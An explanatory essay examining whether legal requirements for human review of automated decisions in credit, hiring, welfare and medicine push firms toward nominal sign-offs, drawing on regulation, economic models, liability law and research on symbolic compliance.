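# Do human oversight requirements push firms toward nominal review?

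## What do human oversight rules require, and when is a review only nominal?

A human oversight rule legally requires a person to review, supervise or be able to overrule an automated system's decisions. Such rules now cover decisions about credit, hiring, welfare benefits and medical care. The European Union has them in its data protection law and its AI Act. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) names Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries that already enforce similar but less specific rules. According to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), keeping a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States. Lawmakers hope that a person will catch the system's mistakes, especially in unusual cases.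 Critics worry that firms, which pay their staff by the hour, will settle for having someone sign off on decisions without properly reviewing them.

Suppose a bank's software scores loan applications and recommends refusing a self-employed plumber. A clerk has to confirm the refusal before the letter goes out. She might see the word "refuse" and click "confirm" within five seconds. Or she might spend ten minutes reading his bank statements, notice that the software treated a quiet winter as a loss of income, work out that his debts are too high anyway, and then click "confirm". Either way, the plumber gets the same letter, and the bank's file holds an application number, the clerk's name, the date and the words "refusal confirmed". Nobody who reads the file later can tell which review happened unless the bank also logs how long the file stayed open or makes the clerk write down her reasons.

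At 1,000 refusals a day, the bank needs one clerk for less than an hour and a half if each confirmation takes five seconds, but about 21 clerks working eight-hour days if each review takes ten minutes.

Nominal review means that a person approves an automated output without the time, information, authority or effort needed to change it. Substantive review means that a person examines the case on its merits and can and does change the outcome when the evidence justifies it. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, similarly contrasts substantive review with "ceremonial" sign-off. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses a similar term, "fictional human oversight", and warns that a recorded review may be poor evidence that anyone could have stopped a harmful decision.

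A review is more than nominal when the reviewer has enough time, information and authority, and actually uses that authority. How much time is enough depends on the task. Checking that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence, to use an example from *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. The reviewer also needs the plumber's documents, some account of how the software reached its score, and enough knowledge of lending to use them. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that this knowledge fades once people only check work they used to do themselves.

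Reviewers may have formal authority to override a system but be unable to use it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help each person would get. Advisers could formally override it. According to the EDPS, however, they had too many clients and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

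From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices where the two disagreed. According to the EDPS, staff had the theoretical power and the understanding to override the system, but performance targets rewarded volume and many staff passed notices along without proper review. The Polish and Australian cases both involve public agencies, so they illustrate how a condition can fail but provide little evidence about firms trying to save money.

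This list is close to one that Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues drew from philosophy, law and psychology in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). They hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the role. The list here replaces fitting intentions with actual exercise, because an auditor can observe what a clerk does but can only guess at what she intends. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, which seems right. A two-minute look at the plumber's file falls somewhere between the two definitions, and how close it comes to substantive review depends on what is in the file.

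### Two hard cases

Suppose the clerk has confirmed 200 refusals in a row and overturned none. She may have stopped reading, or the software may have been right every time. Which is more likely depends on the software's error rate. If one refusal in 1,000 is wrong, and the errors are independent, a run of 200 contains no errors about 82% of the time, and even a careful clerk would have nothing to overturn. If one in 20 is wrong, the chance of 200 correct refusals is roughly 1 in 30,000, so her record is strong evidence that she is not really reviewing them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on generative models in software work, claims that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing, but that rule is too strict for a short run of cases.

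An override rate of zero means little until someone has measured how often the system errs. A clerk who reads every file and agrees with every one meets the definition of substantive review, because she would have changed the outcome if the evidence had called for it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, make the related point that people who watch a system and deliberately leave it alone change nothing in the case at hand, but would have intervened if the output had been defective. The file doesn't show what a reviewer would have done. The bank can test this with a seeded case, which is a file with a known error slipped into the clerk's queue to see whether she catches it.

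The opposite problem arises with an analyst who dismisses alerts by reflex. Say the bank's fraud software raises 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are real. One analyst dismisses nine in ten without reading them, discarding 810 false alerts and 90 real frauds. A colleague reads each alert and dismisses 890 false ones and 10 real ones. Both have an override rate of 90%. That rate mixes two things that *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) separates using terms from signal detection theory: a reviewer's sensitivity (how well she tells bad outputs from good ones) and her response bias (how inclined she is to accept or reject outputs in general).

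The reflexive analyst's review is not substantive, because he doesn't examine outputs on their merits, but it doesn't fit the definition of nominal review neatly either, since he rejects outputs and changes what happens. Sterz and colleagues mention workers in badly designed jobs who overrule a system to feel needed. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore warns against treating a high correction rate as a sign of good oversight, and recommends that auditors read individual cases alongside the numbers.

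### Three forms of rule

Legislators and supervisors have written human review into the rules in different ways, and the form of the rule changes what a firm gains from a reviewer's signature.

Under a threshold rule, adding human review takes a decision or product out of a stricter legal regime. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are solely automated, meaning made with no meaningful human involvement. The restriction applies if the bank's software refuses the plumber online by itself, but not if the clerk has a meaningful part in the refusal.

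An oversight duty requires a firm to provide human review or supervision, and doing so does not exempt the firm from other rules. One example is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including credit scoring. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets the Article as requiring that a human be able to override the system, not just be present. A separate provision requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. Our bank would have to appoint someone who understands the scoring software and can overrule it, and would still have to comply with the rest of the Act.

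By contrast, bank supervisors' guidance asks for review of the model instead of each decision. They call this effective challenge, which means critical review by people with the incentives, competence and influence to force changes. A validation team might rerun the scoring model on old loans, find that it marks down people with seasonal earnings, and make the developers fix it, all without opening the plumber's file. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this layer systemic oversight and treats it as a complement to checks on single outputs. It handles volume far better than a clerk can. But aggregate review in general detects harm to an individual late, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes.

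Satisfying one form of oversight does not satisfy another. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, lists what it expects of a reviewer under the British successor to Article 22 in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) that it updated in March 2026. The reviewer should assess the decision while she can still affect it, have the discretion to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and weigh the relevant data. She should do this for every decision, because any that spot checks miss have had no human involvement. Designing the system does not count as involvement either, so a bank with an excellent validation team but no clerk to review decisions would still be making solely automated ones.

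### A necessary step, or a supervisor who can step in

These rules also put people in different positions, which Baum and Laux call a gate and a switch. The clerk is a gate because no letter goes out until she clicks. If the letters instead went out at five o'clock by default, a supervisor who watched a dashboard and could pull any of them before then would be a switch. An older scale of automation treats these as neighbouring levels, one where the computer acts if the human approves and one where the human has a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that they are different kinds of role.

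A gate produces an approval for every case, even those nobody thought about, and even the most routine mandatory click counts as a human contribution in the causal sense. A switch need not leave a record unless someone uses it. Baum and Laux argue that the wording of Article 22 most naturally describes a gate and that of Article 14 a switch, and they conclude that a well-prepared supervisor may protect people better than a perfunctory approver. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not test it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* draws on older research on automation to argue that supervision has a weakness too, because it depends on vigilance, which declines over time.

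Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, or to miss problems the machine does not flag. Sterz and colleagues explain that it is especially likely with a reliable system, because people then have good reason to turn their attention to other tasks. This complicates any argument about incentives, because nominal review can occur in a firm that did not want it. A clerk with automation bias may confirm the plumber's refusal in five seconds even though her employer gave her ten minutes and wanted her to use them.

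### Three claims to test

The charge that oversight rules push firms toward nominal review contains three claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

1. Oversight rules increase the number of sign-offs.
2. Nominal review is the cheapest way for a firm to comply.
3. The result is worse than having no rule.

To show that rules increase sign-offs, one would want to compare similar firms with and without a rule, or the same firms before and after a change in the law. The evidence so far from the ICO, the British regulator, is suggestive. Its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported automated decision-making in 2024. It adds that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" because the legal category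 of automated decision-making requires the absence of meaningful human involvement. On recruitment, the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers believed their tools only supported decisions, while the evidence indicated that these employers were making solely automated ones. In one case study, a manager glanced at candidates whom the software had marked red and rejected them. These findings are good evidence of nominal review but weaker evidence that the law produced it, since employers had hiring managers long before they had scoring tools.

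The claim about cost needs more careful wording, because on the ICO's reading a token click does not comply at all. It gives a firm only the appearance of compliance, at low cost. Whether that is the cheapest course overall depends on staff costs, the chance of being caught, and the fines and damages that would follow, so useful evidence would cover review times, wages, inspection practices and penalties. Langer and colleagues provide some relevant evidence in their paper on compliance testing. An auditor with a checklist can cheaply confirm that the overseer has been trained and that a stop button exists, and a bank whose clerks spend five seconds on each case could pass. Testing whether overseers catch bad outputs takes studies, expertise and repetition. According to the ICO's impact assessment, when automated decisions go wrong, individuals often bear the losses rather than the organisation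 that deployed the system. Both points support the claim, but neither quantifies it.

The hardest of the three claims to establish is that the result is worse than having no rule. A five-second glance takes little effort and might catch a glaring error, such as a refusal issued to the wrong person. For the rule to do net harm, the sign-off has to displace something better or make people trust the system more than they should. The EDPS suggests that this may happen when organisations test a system less thoroughly because they assume that people will catch its mistakes. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 40 such policies and found evidence that people cannot perform the oversight the policies expect of them. If that is right, the assumption behind the lighter testing is false.

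Nominal review can also harm applicants under threshold rules, which apply only when a decision is solely automated. In Britain, such decisions carry legal safeguards, which an applicant may lose if his automated refusal is wrongly treated as a human decision. He would not have had those safeguards without the rule either. His loss is therefore a reason to prefer an enforced rule to an unenforced one, but it does not show that he would be better off with no rule.

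Evaluating the harm claim therefore requires comparing error rates in final decisions with and without the nominal reviewer, and how much testing firms do with and without a human to fall back on. A single case cannot provide these comparisons. For example, the EDPS describes how the providers of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, relied on oncologists to catch its errors, while many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge it. Nobody knows how much more its makers would have tested the product if they had expected no doctor to check it.

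## Why might a cost-minimising firm choose nominal review?

The argument that firms will settle for nominal review assumes that they keep their costs down, not that they are dishonest. It has four premises. Substantive review takes a lot of staff time. Outsiders can't easily tell it apart from nominal review. Most of the harm from a wrong decision falls on someone other than the firm. And regulators catch a firm with no reviewer more reliably than one whose reviewer doesn't read the files. If all four are true, the cheapest way to stay out of trouble is to pay someone to approve decisions without checking them.

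Nominal review is hard to tell apart from effective review. In an experiment cited by *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. A checklist would still have recorded a qualified human reviewer for every scan. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) adds that nobody has settled how often an auditor should re-examine an oversight process.

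On paper, the law treats a firm with nominal review as in breach, just as it does a firm with no reviewer. The ICO holds that a token click does not comply. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act similarly keep a system in the high-risk class if the person added to it cannot in fact overturn the output. But nominal review is harder to prove. An inspector can discover that a bank has no reviewer by asking for the reviewer's name, whereas to show that the reviewer is careless, she needs timing data, test cases or a long run of bad decisions. Baum and Laux read Article 14 as more demanding than Article 22, but regulators cannot yet enforce it against systems such as credit scoring, because the EU has postponed those duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

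### An invented example

Suppose a lender makes 100,000 automated decisions a year and 2% of them, or 2,000, are wrong. Staff cost €60 an hour. A five-second review of every decision costs €8,333 a year and catches 1% of the errors. A ten-minute review costs €1,000,000 and catches 60%. Each error that gets through does €3,000 of harm, of which the lender expects to pay €300. (How much liability law really charges to firms is a separate matter. These numbers are invented.)

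| | No reviewer | Nominal review (five seconds) | Substantive review (ten minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of review | €0 | €8,333 | €1,000,000 |
| Errors that get through | 2,000 | 1,980 | 800 |
| Lender's expected payments | €600,000 | €594,000 | €240,000 |
| **Total cost to the lender** | **€600,000** | **€602,333** | **€1,240,000** |
| Harm from errors | €6,000,000 | €5,940,000 | €2,400,000 |
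| **Total cost to society (review plus harm)** | **€6,000,000** | **€5,948,333** | **€3,400,000** |

With no rule, the lender uses no reviewer, because the five-second glance costs €8,333 and saves only €6,000 in payments. If the law requires a reviewer and nothing more, the lender switches to nominal review, which costs it an extra €2,333. Substantive review would cost the lender another €637,667, but it would leave society about €2.5 million a year better off than nominal review does. In this example, nominal review is still about €52,000 better for society than no review, so the weak rule does harm only if it has side effects that the table leaves out, such as less testing of the software.

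One way to close the gap is to make errors more expensive for the lender. Moving from a five-second glance to a ten-minute review costs €991,667 and catches 1,180 more errors, or about €840 per error. Substantive review therefore pays only if an uncaught error costs the lender at least about €840, which is 28% of the harm instead of 10%. The five-second glance costs only €417 per error caught. A lender that expected to pay, say, €600 per error would choose nominal review even without a rule, so an investigator who found its clerks clicking through files would be wrong to blame the law.

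The other way is to punish nominal review directly. A €10 million fine would make substantive review cheaper if the lender expected at least a 6.4% chance each year of paying it. (If inspectors sometimes fine careful firms by mistake, nominal review has to raise the chance of a fine by 6.4 percentage points.) If the same fine applied to having no reviewer, an annual chance of only about 0.023%, or one in 4,300, would be enough to make the lender appoint one. Enforcement strong enough to put a reviewer in every firm could be some 270 times too weak to make her read the files. So the premise on regulators doesn't require them to ignore careless review, only to find it harder to prove than a missing reviewer.

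*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) gives a general model of the trade-off, in which a deploying organisation chooses the level of automation that minimises the combined cost of automation, oversight and expected losses from failures. The more severe the losses, the more it should spend on oversight. The result depends on whose losses are counted. The lender would pay for a glance at most if it counted €300 per error, but for ten minutes of review if it counted €3,000.

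### When the argument weakens

The premise about who bears the harm does not hold in some of the areas where firms use automated decisions most. If a bank misses a fraud or lends to someone who can't repay, it loses its own money. Suppose each of the lender's errors costs it €600 in bad debts or lost business, on top of the €300. An uncaught error then costs it €900, and substantive review becomes its cheapest option even without a rule.

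That incentive is probably stronger for approvals than for refusals. A bad loan can cost the bank the whole sum it lent, while a wrong refusal costs it only the profit on one loan, even though the refused plumber may lose the van he needed for work. A bank could sensibly review its approvals carefully and click through its refusals, so an auditor who looked only at approvals would get too favourable an impression of its review.

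Substantive review may also cost less than the example assumes. If a better screen layout let clerks catch the same 60% of errors in three and a half minutes, the lender would choose substantive review at the original €300 per error. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports similar advice from researchers, who also suggest automating decisions where the software is confident and having people handle the harder ones.

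The savings from that second suggestion can be large. Suppose the software can pick out 20,000 hard cases that contain 1,600 of the 2,000 errors. Reviewing each of them for ten minutes costs €200,000 and catches 960 errors, or €208 per error, so even a lender that expects to pay only €300 per error would do it voluntarily. Reviewing the other 80,000 cases in the same way would cost €3,333 per error caught, which is more than the harm an error does. In this version, a law that requires substantive review of every case requires more review than society should want. If the law required only a reviewer, the lender would glance at the easy cases for five seconds each and still read the hard ones. This depends on the software being able to identify the cases it is likely to get wrong, which it may not be able to do.

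The error rate matters in the same way. With the original figures, spending ten minutes on every case is worth its cost to society only if at least about 0.56% of decisions are wrong. Nominal review of a very accurate system may therefore waste less than it seems, although most of the €8,333 spent on clicking through cases is still wasted.

### Paying a reviewer to pay attention

The example also assumes that a lender which pays for ten minutes of attention gets it. In practice a manager can't see how hard a clerk is thinking. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) analyses this problem using an employer and a reviewer. The AI is wrong with probability *p*. The reviewer chooses how much effort to make, and more effort gives her a better chance of catching an error but is harder on her. The employer can see whether the final answers are right but not how much effort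 she made, so it bases her pay on the answers.

A bonus for each correct decision is a weak incentive for a clerk to review carefully, because most decisions are correct whether she does or not. Suppose she values her time at €60 an hour. At the lender's 2% error rate, reading a file for ten minutes instead of five seconds raises the chance that the final decision is correct by only 1.18 percentage points. The bonus would have to be about €840 per correct decision to compensate her for the extra time, and she would collect it on nearly every file. If the software improved until only 0.2% of its decisions were wrong, the bonus would have to be about €8,400.

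Yin and colleagues prove that under any such linear scheme the expected payment has to grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. They also prove that cleverer schemes based on accuracy, including random spot checks on ordinary cases and bonuses for agreeing with colleagues, don't escape the problem. The payment they require may grow more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/*p* for a reviewer who is neutral about risk, but it still grows without limit as the AI gets better. (Their own remedy is to plant seeded cases, so that the clerk's reward depends on errors the employer put there.)

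These results are strong, but they assume a reviewer who cares only about money and effort and whose pay can't fall below zero. If the lender could charge her €840 for each error she missed, it could motivate her much more cheaply, but few people would take that job. Real clerks may also care about doing the work properly or fear losing their jobs. How much those motives would help a firm is an empirical question that can't be settled by the theorems.

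The underlying idea comes from Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call it the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational manager who faces this paradox may delay adopting the AI, drop the human and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, used an earlier model and found that an organisation that wants effort from its staff may invest less in the AI's reliability.

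A law that requires human review prevents a firm from removing the reviewer, but it doesn't make her attention any cheaper. The firm may therefore keep her and stop paying for the attention. This can happen even if the firm would have been willing to pay €1,000,000 for substantive review, because it must also cover the cost of ensuring that she uses her ten minutes to review.

### Liability when checking is costly

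*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, a University of Barcelona working paper by De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), also models what happens when the law makes the user of an AI system pay for the resulting harm. A decision-maker, such as a doctor or an engineer, chooses between a safe option that earns nothing and harms nobody, and a risky one that earns him *V*. With probability *q* conditions are bad, and the risky option does harm *H*, which is larger than *V*, to someone else. He then also loses *d* in reputation.

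An AI system advises a decision-maker. With probability *p*, its information is sound and its answer is right. Otherwise its answer is no better than a coin toss. He can pay *k* to check the advice. The check exposes unsound advice with probability *m* but doesn't reveal the right answer.

If the law makes him pay for all the harm, his decisions are exactly the ones that society would want, because he weighs the cost of checking against all of the damage it might prevent. For a risky activity he checks at all only if the check is good enough for its price:

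*m/k* ≥ *q*(*H* + *d*) / (*V* × [*q*(*H* + *d*) − *V*])

Even then, he checks only when the AI's accuracy is middling. De Chiara and colleagues illustrate their model with *V* = 4, *H* = 20, *d* = 4, *q* = 0.3, *m* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.2. With those values, the formulas imply that he checks a favourable recommendation when the AI's accuracy, *p*, is between about 14% and 89%. Below that range he takes the safe option, and above it he follows the AI unchecked. Both responses are efficient, so in this model it is not a failure that he stops checking when accuracy is high.

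The result changes if he bears only part of the harm. If *H* in the formula is replaced with the share he bears and the other values stay the same, he doesn't check at any accuracy unless that share is at least about 51%. The 28% threshold in the invented example is lower because its numbers are different, but in both calculations a rational user doesn't check below the threshold. The model also supports the point about fraud and credit losses. De Chiara and colleagues show that without a liability rule, the decision-maker's choices get closer to the best ones as he bears more of the harm. If he bears all of it, a liability rule adds nothing.

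One variant comes closer to an oversight duty. The decision-maker is liable unless he checks the AI, which shifts the liability to its developer. If a court can verify that he checked but not what he found, and he has little reputation to lose, then with the same illustrative values he checks favourable recommendations only to shift liability, at any accuracy up to about 95%. He takes the risky option even when the check exposes the advice as unsound. For less dangerous activities, De Chiara and colleagues find that people are more likely to check purely to shift liability when the check is bad at exposing unsound advice, because a check that finds nothing makes the developer liable.

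That variant is the best formal support for the worry about signatures, and it traces the problem to what a court can verify. But it has limits as a model of a bank. A check costs either *k* or nothing, so the decision-maker can't choose a cheap, careless version. There is only one developer, and everyone can afford to pay full compensation. The safe option never hurts anybody, so the model leaves out the harm to a plumber whose loan a bank wrongly refuses. De Chiara and colleagues prove theorems about a rational individual and offer no data on how firms behave.

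### Can a firm prove that its oversight works?

A firm that pays for substantive review would like its customers to know, because they might pay more for it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a September 2026 paper by Andreas Bauer, examines when a contract could make such a claim believable. It considers a firm that sells expert work done with AI and says it keeps people who can step in when the AI fails. The client can't see whether this is true. The firm could prove it by promising a large payment if the work fails, since a firm without capable people would find that promise too expensive to make.

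For this to work, the promised payment must exceed the client's loss, because the client can't always prove that a failure occurred. If she can prove half of all failures, the payment must be at least twice the loss. The firm must also be able to afford the payment, and a court must be willing to enforce it. The model's "penalty ceiling" is the largest multiple of the loss that a court will enforce under a contract, and is unrelated to regulators' fines.

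English courts enforce a penalty clause unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects. Bauer assumes that a court will recognise an interest in human oversight only if penalty clauses already work well enough to show clients which firms have that oversight. The most a court will enforce therefore depends on what people expect it to enforce. In his calibration for England, expectations fall to compensation alone if people initially expect courts to enforce less than 1.77 times the loss, and rise to four times the loss if they initially expect more. American courts don't consider that kind of interest, so the most they will enforce stays at compensation.

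At that level no firm can prove that its oversight is real, so clients won't pay extra for it. Firms with capable reviewers therefore earn no more than firms without them, and the reviewers become a cost to cut. Bauer also finds that the damage can continue after its cause is gone. Some insurers stopped covering generative AI in January 2026, which reduces the amount firms can afford to promise. If that amount falls to 1.5 times the loss for three periods, English expectations collapse and don't recover when the insurance returns, at least in the version of the model without random shocks.

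The weak point is the legal assumption. Bauer says that he knows of no judgment on whether keeping human capability is a legitimate interest, and one ruling against it would reduce the English case to the American one. He chose his values from legal sources and did not estimate them from data. A proof checker has verified part of the mathematics, which is no help with what judges will do. Firms could also write the payment as a price adjustment instead of a penalty, so the harm can't exceed the cost of redrafting. (Bauer discloses that he runs a compliance consultancy.)

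The model is most plausible for businesses that negotiate with each other. A loan applicant doesn't bargain with a bank over how it will review a refusal. But the model's arithmetic about proof also applies to the hypothetical lender. If the lender's expected cost of €300 comes from a one-in-ten chance of paying the full €3,000 loss, an award would have to be 2.8 times the loss to raise the expected cost to €840.

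### Symbolic compliance

These models describe how a firm weighs costs, but largely leave out why a judge or an inspector might accept a nominal reviewer as good enough. Sociologists have studied that question in American employment law. Lauren Edelman's 1992 article on legal ambiguity, summarised in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, begins with the Civil Rights Act, which banned discrimination without clearly defining it. Employers had to work out what compliance meant and how to measure it. Many created visible structures, such as equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Edelman called these structures symbolic because they could signal compliance whether or not they changed how managers treated people.

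Her later work found that the signal often persuaded judges. *When organizations rule* (2011), by Edelman, Linda Krieger and colleagues, examined a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly deferred to employers' structures, and were most likely to do so when plaintiffs lacked clout and when the legal theory required them to rule on a feature of the organisation they couldn't observe. A judge can't easily observe how carefully a clerk reviews a decision, and a refused borrower rarely has much clout.

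Krieger, Best and Edelman found in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* that employers had much better outcomes when judges took the mere presence of such structures as a sign that no discrimination had occurred. That study draws on the same dataset, so it isn't independent confirmation. The correlation also can't rule out that judges relied on the structures in cases employers would have won anyway.

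Michael Power describes a similar development in inspection in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*. From the early 1980s, auditing in Britain and North America spread from company accounts to medicine, technology, teaching and the environment. LSE, where Power is a professor of accounting, attributes this spread to a change in how organisations are governed. Power argues, in part, that auditors increasingly check an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself. A checklist audit of the lender's review process would be an example.

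Some writers on AI now make the same complaint. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that people use the phrase "human in the loop" to make AI systems sound safe, much as companies use greenwashing to sound environmentally responsible. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* treats empty review as a failure of organisational control as well as of human attention. It recommends replacing claims about humans in the loop with explicit tests of whether reviewers can change outcomes.

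Unlike the cost argument, symbolic compliance does not require anyone to calculate anything. A compliance manager may sincerely believe that the law requires only a sign-off screen, especially if every other bank has one. The two explanations also have different implications for fines. On the cost argument, a €10 million fine deters nominal review once the lender sees a 6.4% chance of paying it. If Edelman is right, that chance may fall over time as judges and inspectors get used to firms' sign-off screens and begin to accept them as proof of review. Her evidence comes from workplace discrimination cases that ended in 1999, so applying it to automated decisions is an analogy, but it is a reason to doubt that larger fines alone would be enough.

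## Who pays when a reviewed decision turns out to be wrong?

The hypothetical lender expected to pay only €300 of the €3,000 harm each error caused. How much a real firm pays depends on whom the victim can sue and what the victim can prove. Medicine offers the clearest examples, because a missed diagnosis can do obvious harm and most experiments on blame involve doctors.

Suppose a hospital scans the brain of a man who seems to be having a stroke. Software marks the scan as clear of bleeding, a radiologist confirms the result after a few seconds, and a doctor gives the man a drug that dissolves clots. His brain was bleeding, and the drug causes permanent damage. He could sue the radiologist, the hospital that deployed the software or the company that developed it, and an insurer may pay on behalf of whoever loses. If he can't win against any of them, he bears the cost himself.

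### The reviewer

The patient would probably sue the radiologist for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. In both the United States and Germany, a patient must show that the doctor owed him a duty of care, breached it and so caused his injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*).

American courts often judge carelessness with the Hand formula, which treats a person as negligent if she skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. On the invented lender's figures, ten minutes of review costs about €10 more per file than a glance and prevents about €35 of expected harm, so a glance would be negligent. Htin points out in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that the formula breaks down when software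 detects patterns that no person can see. A radiologist who cannot see a pattern is hardly careless for failing to check it.

The patient must also show that a careful reading would have made a difference. Suppose, as in the lender's case, that careful review catches 60% of errors and a glance catches 1%. Careful review would then have caught about 60% of the errors that a glance missed, which is enough for a court that asks whether care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. If careful review caught only 40% of errors, the patient would lose, even if the reviewer had barely looked. Firms would therefore risk the least liability for nominal review in tasks where people are worst at spotting a machine's mistakes. Some courts instead compensate victims for a lost chance, which in the 40% example would be about 39% of the harm.

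The radiologist may also take the blame for failures she could hardly have prevented. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names people in this position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, its nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system at her expense.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators made it worse by shutting off emergency cooling pumps. They thought too much water was flowing because their readings were misleading, and the control room had no direct gauge of the water level in a key tank. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite a pipe that kept clogging. The newspapers mostly blamed human error.

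A more recent case is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. According to Htin, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide, while Uber paid a civil settlement to the victim's family. Elish's cases are therefore good evidence that the person nearest the accident can be blamed, but much weaker evidence that this person pays the damages.

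People don't always blame the human reviewer when a decision turns out to be wrong. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, had 300 adults read about a legal decision that turned out badly. When the AI had only searched and organised documents, participants rated the reviewer's responsibility at 5.56 out of 7. When the AI had done most of the analysis and the reviewer had mainly confirmed it, the reviewer's rating fell to 3.87 and the AI's rose from 1.99 to 4.76.

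These ratings mix several kinds of blame and don't measure legal liability. The participants also knew how little the reviewer had done, because the story included this. Newspaper readers in 1979 had less information. Elish describes one report that mentioned the plant's design only at the end. A reviewer with little control may escape blame only if someone explains how her employer organised the work.

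### The deployer

The main objection to the crumple zone argument, at least where money is concerned, is that employers are usually liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, a rule known as vicarious liability. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, quote an influential American summary of the law under which the employer owes the employee's entire share. In one Pennsylvania case they describe, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two figures, which put the employer at 64%, above the 60% threshold at which Pennsylvania lets a victim collect the whole award from one defendant.

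A hospital that employs a careless radiologist therefore can't avoid paying damages by pointing to her signature. The signature may even hurt its defence, because the patient's lawyer can name an employee who approved the scan in a few seconds. If no other factors mattered, a firm would gain very little from paying someone just to sign off.

But vicarious liability has limits. It usually doesn't cover independent contractors, and some hospitals contract out the reading of scans. Employees also still bear any criminal conviction or loss of licence themselves. And the employer pays for an employee's negligence only if the victim can prove she was negligent.

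Who pays for the share of fault that jurors assign to the software, which nobody can sue? Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in stories about generative AI, including one in which a system deleted a business's data. About 36% put some fault on the AI. The researchers then explained that the AI could not legally bear fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again among the victim, the deployer and the user who had prompted the system.

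The deployer often didn't absorb all of the AI's share of the fault. One participant first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. After the AI was removed, they assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the user. Under the most common American approach, which deducts the victim's share of the fault, a victim who had lost $100,000 would then receive at most $75,000 instead of $90,000. In 73% of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user. That figure includes people who scaled up everyone's share in proportion. On a stricter measure that allows for scaling, the figure was 27%.

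The user in these stories is not an employee who reviews the system's output. If she were, the deployer would normally pay her share too, and would save money only when blame shifted to the victim. The experiment suggests that deployers may sometimes pay less than their share, but it doesn't show that a reviewer's signature is the reason.

### The developer and the insurer

The patient could also sue the company that made the software. Product liability law holds manufacturers responsible for harm from defective products, and under strict liability the patient does not have to prove that anyone was careless. However, some courts in the United States may not treat software as a product, and a defect in an opaque system is hard to prove.

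Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, argues that a human in the loop gives developers a further defence. A developer can write a manual or contract that requires a person to watch the system and correct it. If the system fails and that person doesn't step in, the developer can blame her for the harm or rely on a clause that limits its own liability. Tesla instructs drivers in its manual to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to act at all times. In 2023 it won two trials over Autopilot crashes after blaming the drivers. The defence didn't fully protect Tesla in August 2025, when a federal jury in Miami put a third of the fault for a fatal Autopilot crash on the company and the rest on the driver.

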